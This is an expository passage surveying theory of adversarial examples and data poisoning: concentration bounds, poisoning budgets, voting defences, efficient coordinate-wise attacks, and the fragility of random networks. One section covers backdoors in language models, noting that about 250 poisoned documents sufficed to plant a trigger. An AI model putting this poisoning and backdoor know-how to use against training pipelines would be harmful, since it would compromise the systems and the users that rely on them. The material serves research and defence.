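*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) compares the assumptions of twelve theoretical results. Six cover arbitrary classifiers, and all six assume that the attacked inputs are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. The results that allow an arbitrary input restrict the classifier instead, for example to linear models or networks with random weights. No result in the comparison proves that small attacks are inevitable for every classifier on every kind of data, and the examples above show that such a proof is impossible.

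Concentration isn't the only possible cause of vulnerability. In one result from the survey, the data has well-separated classes, yet every accurate network of a certain size is vulnerable, while some larger network is both accurate and stable. Bastounis and colleagues accept that there is a gap between the theorems and practical systems, but consider the theory a plausible high-level explanation for why current classifiers are vulnerable. They expect later work to use assumptions that are more realistic and easier to check.

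Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, studies how the vulnerable share of the data grows with the budget for a particular classifier. The data lies on an m-dimensional surface, and the attacker may leave it. When the budget rises from r to r + t, Huang finds that each newly vulnerable part grows roughly like

t^((m − d)/β),

for small t. Here d is the dimension of the set from which the new part spreads, and β describes how fast the required budget rises away from that set. If the vulnerable region advances along a smooth front, d = m − 1 and β = 1, so it grows in proportion to t. If a new region appears around a single point and the required budget rises quadratically, d = 0 and β = 2, so it grows like t^(m/2), which is very slow at first when m is large.

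This law describes local growth, up to constant factors, under regularity conditions on the classifier and the data. It doesn't replace a concentration bound, which gives a minimum for every classifier but little information about the shape of any one classifier's errors. Huang also distinguishes whether a nearby failure exists from whether a particular attack can reach it. An attack that follows misleading local information can miss a failure well within its budget, so a failed attack doesn't show that the vulnerable share is small.

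## Tampering with training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training examples instead of the inputs to a trained classifier. The bound for product measures applies here too, with each labelled example as one coordinate.

### A training set as a single point

Suppose a learner receives m independent examples, each an input with its correct label. The training set is one point in a product space with m coordinates. An attacker who can replace up to b examples can turn the training set into any other within Hamming distance b.

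If the learner is deterministic, the training set determines the classifier. Let B be the set of training sets from which the learner produces a bad classifier, such as one with an error rate above 5%, and let δ be the probability that a random training set is in B. B now plays the part of the error region. By the product-measure bound, at most exp(−b²/m)/δ of all training sets are more than b replacements away from B. Setting this equal to γ gives the poisoning theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues. With a budget of

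b = √(m·ln(1/(δγ))),

an attacker can make the learner fail with probability at least 1 − γ.

Suppose the learner fails on 1% of training sets and the attacker wants it to fail on 99%. Then δ and γ are both 0.01, and b is about 3.03·√m. For 10,000 examples this is about 303 replacements, or 3% of the data. For a million examples it is about 3,035, or 0.3%.

The attacker doesn't need false labels, because every training set in B is correctly labelled. Honest sampling could have produced the altered set, so checking its labels won't reveal the tampering. For example, suppose half of all photographs show indoor scenes, and a learner mislabels a certain test image only if at least 5,117 of its 10,000 training photographs are indoor scenes. As with fair bits, this happens about 1% of the time, and to make it 99% likely the attacker must replace up to 233 outdoor photographs with indoor ones. So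 no theorem about all learners could lower the budget of 303 by more than about a quarter.

If the attacker can make more replacements on some training sets than on others, the earlier bound on average distance shows that an average of √(m·ln(1/δ)/2) replacements is enough to make failure certain. For δ = 1%, that average is about 152 replacements for 10,000 examples and 1,517 for a million.

The same argument covers targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one particular test input x. B is then the set of training sets that lead to an error on x, and δ is its probability. (The printed average budget for this version lacks the factor of 2, but the proof supplies it.)

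The failure may be less serious than these numbers make it seem. If a learner's error rate is almost always between 4.9% and 5.1%, and exceeds 5.1% for only 1% of training sets, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker can push it above 5.1%. The targeted version avoids this problem, but *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) points out that such results don't establish what share of test inputs is vulnerable. With an average error rate of 1%, the learner might get each input wrong for 1% of training sets, and then the attacker can pick any target. Or it might always get the same 1% of inputs wrong and almost never the rest, and then the attacker gains very little.

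### What the theorem assumes

Many learners make random choices, such as the starting weights of a network. If the attacker knows these choices in advance, the learner is effectively deterministic and the theorem applies. Otherwise, B has to depend only on the data. For example, it could contain the training sets after which the learner mislabels x with probability at least one half. The theorem then doesn't apply to a learner that has a 1% chance of mislabelling x whatever the training set, because B is empty, and replacing training examples can't raise that chance.

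The attacker must also see the whole training set before replacing anything, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who can add examples but can't see the rest, or who has to act before later examples arrive. The theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to find a nearby bad training set, although *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* gives a polynomial-time attack that handles examples as they arrive.

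Real datasets often violate the assumption that examples are independent. Suppose 10,000 examples consist of 1,000 groups of ten identical copies. Only the groups are independent, and replacing one group means replacing ten examples, so the guaranteed budget rises from about 303 examples to about 960.

Finally, the theorem gives a budget that is a vanishing share of the data only if the failure probability δ isn't exponentially small, and the error rate in a normal Lévy family has the same restriction. If δ is about exp(−c·m), the budget is at least √c·m, a fixed share of the data. Learners can easily fail this rarely when the required error rate is fixed. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate rules is always right, and the learner picks any rule that fits all 10,000 examples. A rule with an error rate above 1% fits them all with probability at most 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the learner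 picks such a rule with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁴¹. To make this outcome 99% likely, the budget in the theorem must be at least 991.

An attacker may need far fewer replacements than that. A rule that is wrong on slightly over 1% of inputs is wrong on only about 100 of the training examples. If the attacker replaces those with examples the rule gets right, the rule fits all the training data and the learner cannot rule it out. But the number of replacements needed still grows in proportion to m.

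Mahloujifar and colleagues note that standard learning guarantees usually show only that the probability of error on a single test input falls like a power of m. At such error probabilities, the tampering budget is still √m up to logarithmic factors.

### Attackers who control a random share of the data

Earlier attacks gave the attacker less choice. In p-tampering, which Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, study, each example comes under the attacker's control with independent probability p. The attacker must replace it as it arrives, without knowing later examples, and must use a correct label. Their attack estimates how likely the learner is to fail if the remaining examples are honest, and favours replacements that raise this probability. For a deterministic learner, it raises the failure probability from δ to at least

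δ/(1 − p(1 − δ)),

apart from an arbitrarily small loss. The gain is about p·δ(1 − δ) when p is small. With p = 3% and δ = 1%, the failure probability rises only to 1.03%. An attacker who can choose which 3% of 10,000 examples to replace can raise it to about 99%.

An attacker can do much more harm by choosing which training examples to replace than by controlling a random subset. Suppose a learner fails only if its 10,000 examples include none of some rare type, which happens for 1% of training sets. A typical training set has about five examples of this type. On 99% of training sets, an attacker who can choose what to replace can remove them all with at most ten replacements. An attacker who controls a random 3% of the examples will rarely control all the rare ones, and can raise the failure probability only from 1% to 1.15%.

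Ordinary learning, where the aim is a low error rate on random inputs, still works under p-tampering for any p below 1 if some candidate rule is always right. That rule fits the altered data because every label is still correct, and with enough data the untouched examples rule out the bad candidates. If the attacker can use false labels, mislabeling a random half of the examples makes two-class data useless.

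The result changes if the attacker sees the examples before choosing which fraction p of them to replace. The 2017 paper shows that learning can then be impossible even with correct labels, because the attacker can remove every example that distinguishes two candidate rules.

These attacks are closely related to collective coin flipping, a problem in cryptography in which several players exchange random messages to produce one random bit, while an attacker who corrupts some of them tries to control it. In poisoning, the training examples correspond to the players, and the bit to whether the learner fails. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015) recounts a 1985 result by Ben-Or and Linial. If each of n players sends a random bit and the majority decides, the outcome withstands about √n corruptions, even when the attacker chooses whom to corrupt during the protocol. *A Tight Lower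 Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020) proves that no protocol does better, up to logarithmic factors. With about √n corruptions, an attacker can almost always force one of the two outcomes, though not necessarily the one they prefer.

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) considers data pooled from several parties, such as hospitals. The attacker corrupts k of K parties and can alter a share p of the data from each. If the attacker picks the parties at random, each example is open to tampering with probability q = p·k/K, although not independently of the others. Corrupting 10 of 100 hospitals and altering 30% of their data gives q = 3%, which is roughly equivalent to controlling a random 3% of the examples.

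### Learners that vote

A learner can resist targeted poisoning by dividing its data into disjoint parts, training a classifier on each and taking a majority vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies this method to neural networks. Each inserted or deleted example affects only one part, so the margin of the vote guarantees a minimum number of insertions or deletions needed to change each prediction. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote for one label and 300 for another, an attacker must change at least 200 votes to change the outcome, which takes at least 200 insertions or deletions.

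Levine and Feizi could guarantee that predictions for at least half of the test images would withstand more than 500 images inserted into the training set on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Splitting the training data into more parts makes the vote harder to overturn but leaves fewer examples for each classifier, which is a greater problem when the data is harder to learn.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, prove that this approach works in general when some candidate rule is always right. If the tampering budget b grows more slowly than m, any class of rules that is learnable without an attack remains learnable. The learner splits the data into about √(b·m) parts of √(m/b) examples each. For m = 1,000,000 and b = 100, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the parts. If b is 3,035,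 the number of replacements in the poisoning theorem, there are about 55,000 parts of 18 examples, and the attacker can affect 5.5% of them.

This is compatible with the poisoning theorem because voting makes the failure probability extremely small for most inputs. If each of 1,000 classifiers independently has a 10% chance of mislabelling x, the majority is wrong with probability below 10⁻²²⁰, and an attacker typically has to change about 400 votes. Inputs on which the small classifiers often disagree remain vulnerable, but there are few of them if each part contains enough data.

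Gao and colleagues also give a simpler defence for a learner whose random choices are secret. The learner trains one classifier on only √(m/b) randomly chosen examples. With the same million examples and 100 replacements, it uses 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. Unlike voting, this method can't certify individual predictions.

Neither defence works in general against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues show this with points on two parallel circles, one above the origin and one below, each point labelled by its circle. To attack a test point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane through the origin fits the altered labels perfectly, so the learner can't detect that they are false. With enough data, this attack makes any learner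 that would otherwise succeed mislabel almost every target.

In high dimensions, concentration on the sphere lets this attack succeed with fewer changed labels. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere in n dimensions, and a plane through its centre determines the true labels. The attacker tilts the plane just past the test point and flips the labels of the points between its old and new positions. A tilt of θ radians changes a share θ/π of the labels. For n = 500, about 99% of points are within 0.115 radians of the true plane, so flipping little more than 3.7% of the labels is enough for almost any target. On a globe (n = 3), the same attack requires flipping about 45%. Gao and colleagues prove that learning remains possible on this data only if the number of examples the attacker can change becomes negligible compared with m/√n as the number of training examples, m, grows.

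### The lowest possible error under targeted attack

Hanneke and colleagues determine how much error is unavoidable when an attacker can replace a share η of the training examples. This error depends on the VC dimension D of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If one of the rules is always right, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee against targeted attacks is proportional to η·D and doesn't fall as the training set grows.

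Voting achieves this rate. The learner uses about 7ηm parts, so the attacker can affect at most a sixth of them. If the attacked vote is wrong, at least a third of the classifiers must have been wrong without the attack. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most six times the average error of one classifier. The best known method for the individual classifiers has an error of at most 7ηD on parts of this size, so the vote's error under attack is at most 42ηD.

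The lower bound uses D inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, with all but one having probability η/2 each. A rare input appears about ηm/2 times in the training set, so the attacker can usually relabel every copy. The learner can then only guess its label, because it can't be inferred from the other examples. This forces an error of at least η·D/32, as long as that is below 1%. For η = 0.01% and D = 10, the upper bound is 4.2% and the lower bound is 0.003%, so the unavoidable error is still quite uncertain.

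*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a more general limit. Roughly, if a task takes N clean examples to learn, no defence can withstand more than about m/N poisoned examples in a training set of size m. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

### Noisy labels

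When no rule is always right, an attacker can use concentration to defeat any deterministic learner. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a biased coin. The learner sees m tosses and must predict the next one, while the attacker knows the next toss and can alter some of the earlier ones. Suppose the learner predicts heads if every toss it sees is heads, and tails if every toss is tails. As the coin's chance of heads rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts heads moves continuously from 0 to 1, so it equals one half at some bias.

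For a coin with that bias, the sequences that lead to each prediction have total probability one half. By the product-measure bound, changing 315 of 10,000 tosses is enough to make the prediction wrong for at least 99.99% of sequences, whereas random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that randomised learners can do much better. Under attack, a randomised learner can keep its error within about √(η·D) of the best rule's, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on this rate. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of errors the rule makes on the training data, so replacing a few examples changes the probabilities only slightly.

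A suitable version of the learner achieves the same guarantee even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices before altering the data. Once those choices are fixed, the learner is deterministic and fails badly for some coin bias. But the coin's bias is already set, so the attacker can't choose it to match the random choices.

### Backdoors in language models

In a backdoor attack, poisoned training data makes a model misbehave whenever its input contains a chosen trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. By comparison, for 100 million documents, the poisoning theorem gives a budget of about 30,000 documents at δ = γ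 = 1%.

The results don't conflict, because the theorem gives a number of replacements that is always enough, and a particular attack may need fewer. The theorem covers every deterministic learner and every bad outcome that already has some probability δ, and the replacements look like ordinary data. The backdoor attack inserts documents that honest sampling would almost never produce, and causes behaviour that a clean model would almost never show.

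The finding also doesn't contradict the results on voting, because it concerns models that were each trained on all their data together. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. But a developer would need more than 500 separately trained language models, each with less than 0.2% of the data, to withstand 250 poisoned documents.

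## Whether an attacker can find the nearby errors efficiently

The theorems about test inputs and training sets prove that a bad point lies close to almost every starting point, but they don't give a practical way to find it. About 10²⁷⁵ strings lie within 117 flips of any given string of 10,000 bits, so an attacker can't check them all. Cryptography relies on the same kind of difficulty. A short key can protect a long message because trying every key would take too long, even though it would eventually reveal the message. If adversarial examples were as hard to find, a classifier could be safe in practice even with errors close to almost every input.

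Computational concentration means that an efficient algorithm can find nearby points in a target set S, where S has probability at least ε. The algorithm receives a random input x, can draw fresh inputs from the same distribution, and can test whether any point it chooses is in S. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, it must return a point of S within a given distance of x. Its running time must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. In an attack on a classifier, S is the error region, ε is the error rate, and 1 − δ is the adversarial risk the attacker achieves.

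*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that every product measure has this property under Hamming distance, with a budget of order √(n·ln(1/(εδ))). The bound on the distance to the nearest error has the same form, so an efficient attacker needs at most a constant multiple of the changes that bound allows.

### Deciding one coordinate at a time

The method comes from attacks on coin-tossing protocols. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz studied an attacker who must choose which players to corrupt before seeing their messages. With long messages, their attack takes exponential time, and the attacker can't always choose which outcome to force. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody let the attacker see each value before deciding whether to change it. The attacker can then always push towards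 S in polynomial time.

The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of p, the probability of ending in S if the coordinates already settled stay as they are and the rest are random. To estimate p, the attacker fills in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counts how often the result is in S. In the version by Etesami and colleagues, the rule for each coordinate depends on a small number λ:

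1. If some value would multiply p by at least e^λ, use the best value.
2. Otherwise, if the actual value would multiply p by e^(−λ) or less, replace it with the best value.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

If the estimates are exact, this always ends in S, because no step can reduce p to zero and p must be either 0 or 1 once every coordinate is settled.

To count the changes, we follow ln p, which rises from ln ε to 0. Each change contributes at least λ, while random variation in the coordinates lowers ln p by at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. If K is the average number of changes, then λK − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε). The best choice of λ gives

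K ≤ √(2n·ln(1/ε)).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, this is 304 changes, twice the 152 that McDiarmid's inequality guarantees for the average distance to S. For a fixed budget, Etesami and colleagues show that the probability of needing k or more changes is at most exp(nλ² − kλ)/ε. Choosing λ = k/(2n) makes a budget of 2√(n·ln(1/(εδ))) sufficient, or 607 changes for 99% of inputs. (The budget printed at the end of their proof multiplies the logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ instead of adding them, but this tail bound gives the form in the theorem.)

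Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had used an additive rule, which changes a coordinate if doing so raises p by at least a fixed amount τ. Each coordinate left unchanged can lower p by up to τ, and together these coordinates have an effect of about τ·√n. To keep this effect from cancelling an initial probability of ε, τ must be of order ε/√n or less, so the number of changes grows like √n/ε. Their upper bound on the average number of changes for raising an error rate of ε = 1% to 99% is (2/ε)·√(n·ln 200), or about 46,000 at n = 10,000. This is more than the number of coordinates, and the guarantee becomes nontrivial only above n ≈ 212,000. The multiplicative rule avoids the problem because it gives a fall from 1% to 0.5% the same weight as a fall from 100% to 50%.

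### The attack on a vote

Suppose again that 10,000 voters toss fair coins and a motion needs 5,117 yes votes, so it passes 1% of the time. S is the set of outcomes in which the motion passes, and λ is 0.030, so the attacker acts when one vote would change p by about 3%.

A first yes vote would raise p only from 1% to 1.027%, so the attacker leaves the first vote alone. Near the start, the attacker turns a no vote into a yes vote only if p has fallen to about 0.3%. That threshold rises to about 16% with 2,500 votes left and about 80% with 100 left. This strategy keeps it possible for the motion to pass throughout the count without using changes on votes that may not matter.

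A normal approximation suggests that the attack changes about 130 votes on average. An attacker who knew that only the total mattered would need about 117. The general bound of 304 is higher partly because it must hold for every target set, and partly because it counts a vote as changed even when the attacker's choice matches the original vote.

### Reductions to other distances

Etesami and colleagues extend the result to another space using a pair of efficient maps, one into a space where the attack already works and one back. Each map must approximately turn one space's distribution into the other's. The map back must not stretch distances much, and applying both maps in turn must return a point close to the original. The attacker maps the input into the space where the attack works, runs the attack there, and maps the result back.

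For Gaussian data under L1 distance, the other space consists of strings of n² fair bits. A Gaussian coordinate with value x_i becomes a block of n bits, about n/2 + x_i·√n/2 of which are ones. Flipping one bit moves the coordinate by about 2/√n. The attack on n² bits needs on the order of n·√ln(1/(εδ)) flips, so the total L1 distance is of order √(n·ln(1/(εδ))). Rounding adds at most another term of order √n. Up to a constant factor, this matches the distance at which errors are guaranteed to exist.

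Under L2 distance, the known attack is much weaker and only partly matches the existence theorems for spheres and Gaussian data. It changes about √n coordinates, and nearly all Gaussian coordinates have size at most of order √ln n, so it moves the input by about n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees an error within a constant distance. For n = 10,000, replacing 607 coordinates with fresh random values moves an input by about 35, whereas 99% of inputs have an error within 4.65 if the error rate is 1%. On the unit sphere, the corresponding distances scale as n^(−1/4) for the attack and n^(−1/2) for the nearest error. Etesami and colleagues point out that their L2 result isn't optimal.

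### Why the attacker must query distant points

Testing random points near x until one is in S can be inefficient. Suppose a string has 5,050 ones and S contains the strings with at most 5,000. Changing any 50 of the ones to zeros reaches S, but flipping 50 random bits does so with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵, and flipping 100 random bits with a probability below one in a million.

An attacker who knows the rule can simply flip ones. Etesami and colleagues therefore consider a vote in which each bit secretly counts either for or against the motion. They prove that an attacker who chooses all the test points in advance, within distance n^(1−c) of x for some constant c > 0, can't reliably reach S with any polynomial number of tests. (Their abstract describes the lower bound as exponential.)

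Adapting the tests to earlier answers doesn't help if every test point is within the attacker's budget. Every answer is "no" until a test succeeds and the attack ends, so the attacker could have written the whole list of test points in advance. An efficient attacker must therefore test some points that are too far away to use as adversarial examples. The coordinate-by-coordinate attack does this whenever it fills in the remaining coordinates at random, and the attacker learns from the answers which way each coordinate counts.

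### What the attack requires

A polynomial-time attack can still take very long. Estimating a probability of 1% to within 1% of its value takes about a million random completions, so doing this for both values of each of 10,000 bits takes about 20 billion tests. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove a running time that grows like n¹² for their earlier attack, although they were not trying to make it practical.

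To test whether an arbitrary input is in the error region, an attacker also needs its true label, but the input may look like noise. An attacker who only wants to change the prediction needs just the classifier's output. In a poisoning attack, each test requires training the learner on a whole altered training set.

Etesami and colleagues extend their attack from independent to dependent coordinates, but only when the attacker makes changes while the sequence is still being produced, so that later values respond to earlier changes. A coin-tossing protocol can work this way, but in a finished photograph the other pixels stay the same when an attacker alters one.

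Attacks on neural networks usually avoid the computation that random completions require by following the gradient, as in the concentric spheres experiment. That can be very fast, but it can't work for every error region, because a classifier's output may be flat almost everywhere.

The dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable for an attacker who has only a membership test. Suppose S contains the strings that match a secret pattern in 40 secret positions, so that ε is about 10⁻¹². A random string is on average 20 bit flips from S. But any given test succeeds with probability about 10⁻¹² over the choice of secret, and the attacker learns almost nothing from a failure, so finding a string in S takes about a trillion tests. A very low error rate can therefore protect a classifier from this kind of attacker even when its errors are close by.

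Other work counts the attacker's queries and ignores computing time. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers a perfect attacker, who always finds an adversarial example if there is one, and shows that if such an attacker needs few queries, robust learning can succeed with few training examples. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, require the attacker to achieve only half the adversarial risk possible with full knowledge of the classifier. Their attacker knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set.

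Głuch and Urbanke derive their lower bound by counting. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can choose among at most 2^q ways of perturbing the inputs. If each way works against at most one in 10³⁰ of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs at least about 100 queries. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on two parallel line segments, they prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the size of the training set, because an attacker who learns the boundary in one place learns little about it elsewhere. For quadratic networks on the concentric spheres, their lower bound is proportional to the dimension n. At n = 500 that is a weak defence unless the constant is large, since an attacker can easily make thousands of queries.

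### Robustness from digital signatures

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, use digital signatures to construct problems in which limits on an attacker's computation protect the classifier. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message.

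The construction starts with any classifier that has error rate α and that an attacker can fool by changing b bits. In the new problem, each input consists of the original input x, a short signature of x, and the public key, with fresh keys for every input. The new classifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier labels x as before. Otherwise, it reports tampering, which counts as a failed attack.

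An attacker who changes x must also forge a signature. The attacker could avoid the forgery by replacing the public key with their own, so Garg and colleagues store the key in an error-correcting code, which recovers the original key unless the attacker changes more than a fixed share of its bits. Suppose the signature has 512 bits, the encoded key has 100,000, and the code corrects errors in up to 10% of the key's bits. Then an efficient attacker who changes at most 10,000 bits can't raise the error rate noticeably above α. An attacker with unlimited computing time could try every possible signature and would need at most b + 512 changes.

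In a second construction, the classifier doesn't report tampering. Inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 carry copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid, so it makes no errors on untampered inputs. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 within the budget, because that would require spoiling every copy. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes just one valid signature, but only an attacker with unlimited computing time can find one. Such an attacker succeeds on half of all inputs.

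These results are compatible with computational concentration because a signature depends on the message, so the coordinates aren't independent. If an attacker fixes part of x and fills in the other bits independently, the signature is almost never valid. The attack would work if it altered the sequence while it was still being produced, because whoever produced the later coordinates would sign the altered message. The second construction also has an empty error region, so an attack on it succeeds only under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions.

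The signature authenticates the input but doesn't make the underlying classifier more robust. An attacker who could replace the entire input would generate new keys and sign the new message. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed these problems for the purpose, and leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can benefit from computational hardness.

A converse also holds. Suppose efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some learner, and that one can efficiently sample the data and check distances. For a random input x, one can write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the adversarial examples within the budget. Combining many such formulas produces puzzles that almost always have a solution, but which no efficient algorithm can solve with more than negligible probability. An unconditional proof that a classifier is protected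 in this way would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

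## Isoperimetry applied to particular networks

The theorems so far apply to every classifier, so they can't explain why one network is more fragile than another with the same error rate. Those about error regions also give no bound when a classifier makes no errors. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that the most interesting tasks are those that some classifier solves robustly, since small changes to images rarely fool people. For such tasks, an explanation of why a network has adversarial examples has to involve the network itself.

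Isoperimetry can still show that, at any given input, most networks with random weights are fragile. It also limits how smoothly a network with few parameters can fit noisy labels when the training inputs come from a concentrated distribution.

### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The simplest random network is a single weighted sum w·x of d inputs, whose sign is the predicted label. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is typically about ‖x‖/√d when w points in a random direction. For d = 3,072, a perturbation of 4.7% of the length of x is enough to change the label in 99% of these networks. This holds for any x, without assumptions about the data.

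Daniely and Schacham proved that random ReLU networks behave in much the same way if each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covers two-layer networks with much wider layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any constant depth. All these networks are nearly linear around a typical input, so moving a short distance along the gradient changes the label.

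### Rotating the input instead of the weights

In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Amit Daniely studies convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. An input has k positions, each with d values, or channels. An attack succeeds if it changes the sign of the network's output (the prediction-change definition).

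Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position of a fixed input x has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. If those weights come from a distribution that rotations leave unchanged, as independent normal weights do, the rotated weights are just as likely as the original ones. Evaluating a random network at x is therefore equivalent to drawing a network g and evaluating it at a random rotation of x.

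We can now hold g fixed and treat the rotation as the random point. Let A be the set of rotations for which g is positive and B the set for which it is negative. Suppose the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). Reversing the sign of the input then reverses the sign of the output. If d is even, this reversal is itself a rotation, so A and B each have probability one half (ignoring outputs of exactly zero). On SO(d), one of the normal Lévy families, the isoperimetric inequality gives

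μ(A_r) ≥ 1 − exp(−(d−2)·r²/32),

and the same for B. All but a fraction 2·exp(−(d−2)·r²/32) of rotations are therefore within r of both sets. Whatever sign g has at such a rotation, it has the other sign at another rotation within r.

To turn this into a distance between inputs, write x as a matrix X with d rows and k columns. Rotations U and V turn it into UX and VX, and

‖UX − VX‖ ≤ ‖U − V‖·‖X‖_sp.

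The spectral norm ‖X‖_sp is the largest factor by which X stretches any vector, and it is never greater than the length ‖X‖. Two rotations that differ by r therefore produce inputs at most r·‖X‖_sp apart. Undoing the random rotation leaves this distance unchanged and gives a neighbour of x itself. Setting r = τ/√(d−2), we find that with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32) the label changes within a distance of

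τ·‖X‖_sp/√(d−2).

A probability of 99% requires τ ≈ 13. In a fully connected network, all the input values act as channels of a single position. With 3,072 values, the distance is 23.5% of the input's length, five times the exact figure for a single weighted sum.

For a convolutional network, d is the number of channels, not the number of pixels. An ordinary colour image has only three channels, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it. With 512 channels and 1,024 positions, the distance is 58% of the input's length if every position holds the same values, but about 4% if all the values are independent and random.

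With odd activations, the later layers can have any weights, width or depth, as long as they are independent of the first layer. Training breaks this independence because each layer adapts to the others. ReLU is not an odd function, so Daniely has to show separately that neither output sign is too rare. For constant depth and enough channels, each sign occurs on at least a 1/log d fraction of the rotations with high probability. This bound fails for very deep ReLU networks, which Bartlett and colleagues show can compute a nearly constant function when their weights are random. Such a function has no adversarial examples.

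### Finding the nearby input

Daniely's proof shows that a rotation with the opposite sign is close, but it gives no algorithm for finding one because it uses only the probabilities of the two sets. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves that a gradient step finds an adversarial example for random fully connected networks, with no upper limit on width. The proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction.

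Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for convolutional networks. If no input value exceeds 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of constant length changes the label with probability at least 95%. When most values are not close to zero, that step is about 1/√(d·k) of the input's length, so its relative size now shrinks with the number of positions as well as the number of channels. The proof bounds how much a random convolution can stretch its input, rather than using isoperimetry. It requires smooth activations, constant depth and limits on the number of channels in each layer.

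None of these theorems covers trained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, while the theory for random networks suggests a distance of about one unit. The scale is similar, but the experiment doesn't test whether near-linearity is the cause. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that does cover trained networks. It shows that two-layer ReLU networks are fragile if gradient training fits every training example and there are at most about √d examples, which is only 28 for MNIST.

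### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study networks that fit their training data, and assume that the data is concentrated. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the smallest L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and its sign is the predicted label. If f(x) = 1, an attacker must move x by at least 1/L to change the label. A small L therefore guarantees robustness, but a large L doesn't show that attacks are easy, because f may be steep only where inputs rarely fall.

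Suppose there are N training inputs in d dimensions, scaled to have a typical length of about 1. The premise is that every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2c·L²)), for some constant c. This is the normal Lévy property, stated for functions instead of sets. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are partly random, so even the best prediction has an expected squared error of σ². Then, with high probability, every network in a class with p parameters whose training error is at most σ² − ε has

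Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ)·√(N·d/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. About N parameters are usually enough to fit N labels, but a smooth fit takes about N·d.

The proof starts with a function f, fixed before the data are drawn, and labels that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values. By concentration, f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half the training inputs have that label, so f fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−N·d/L²).

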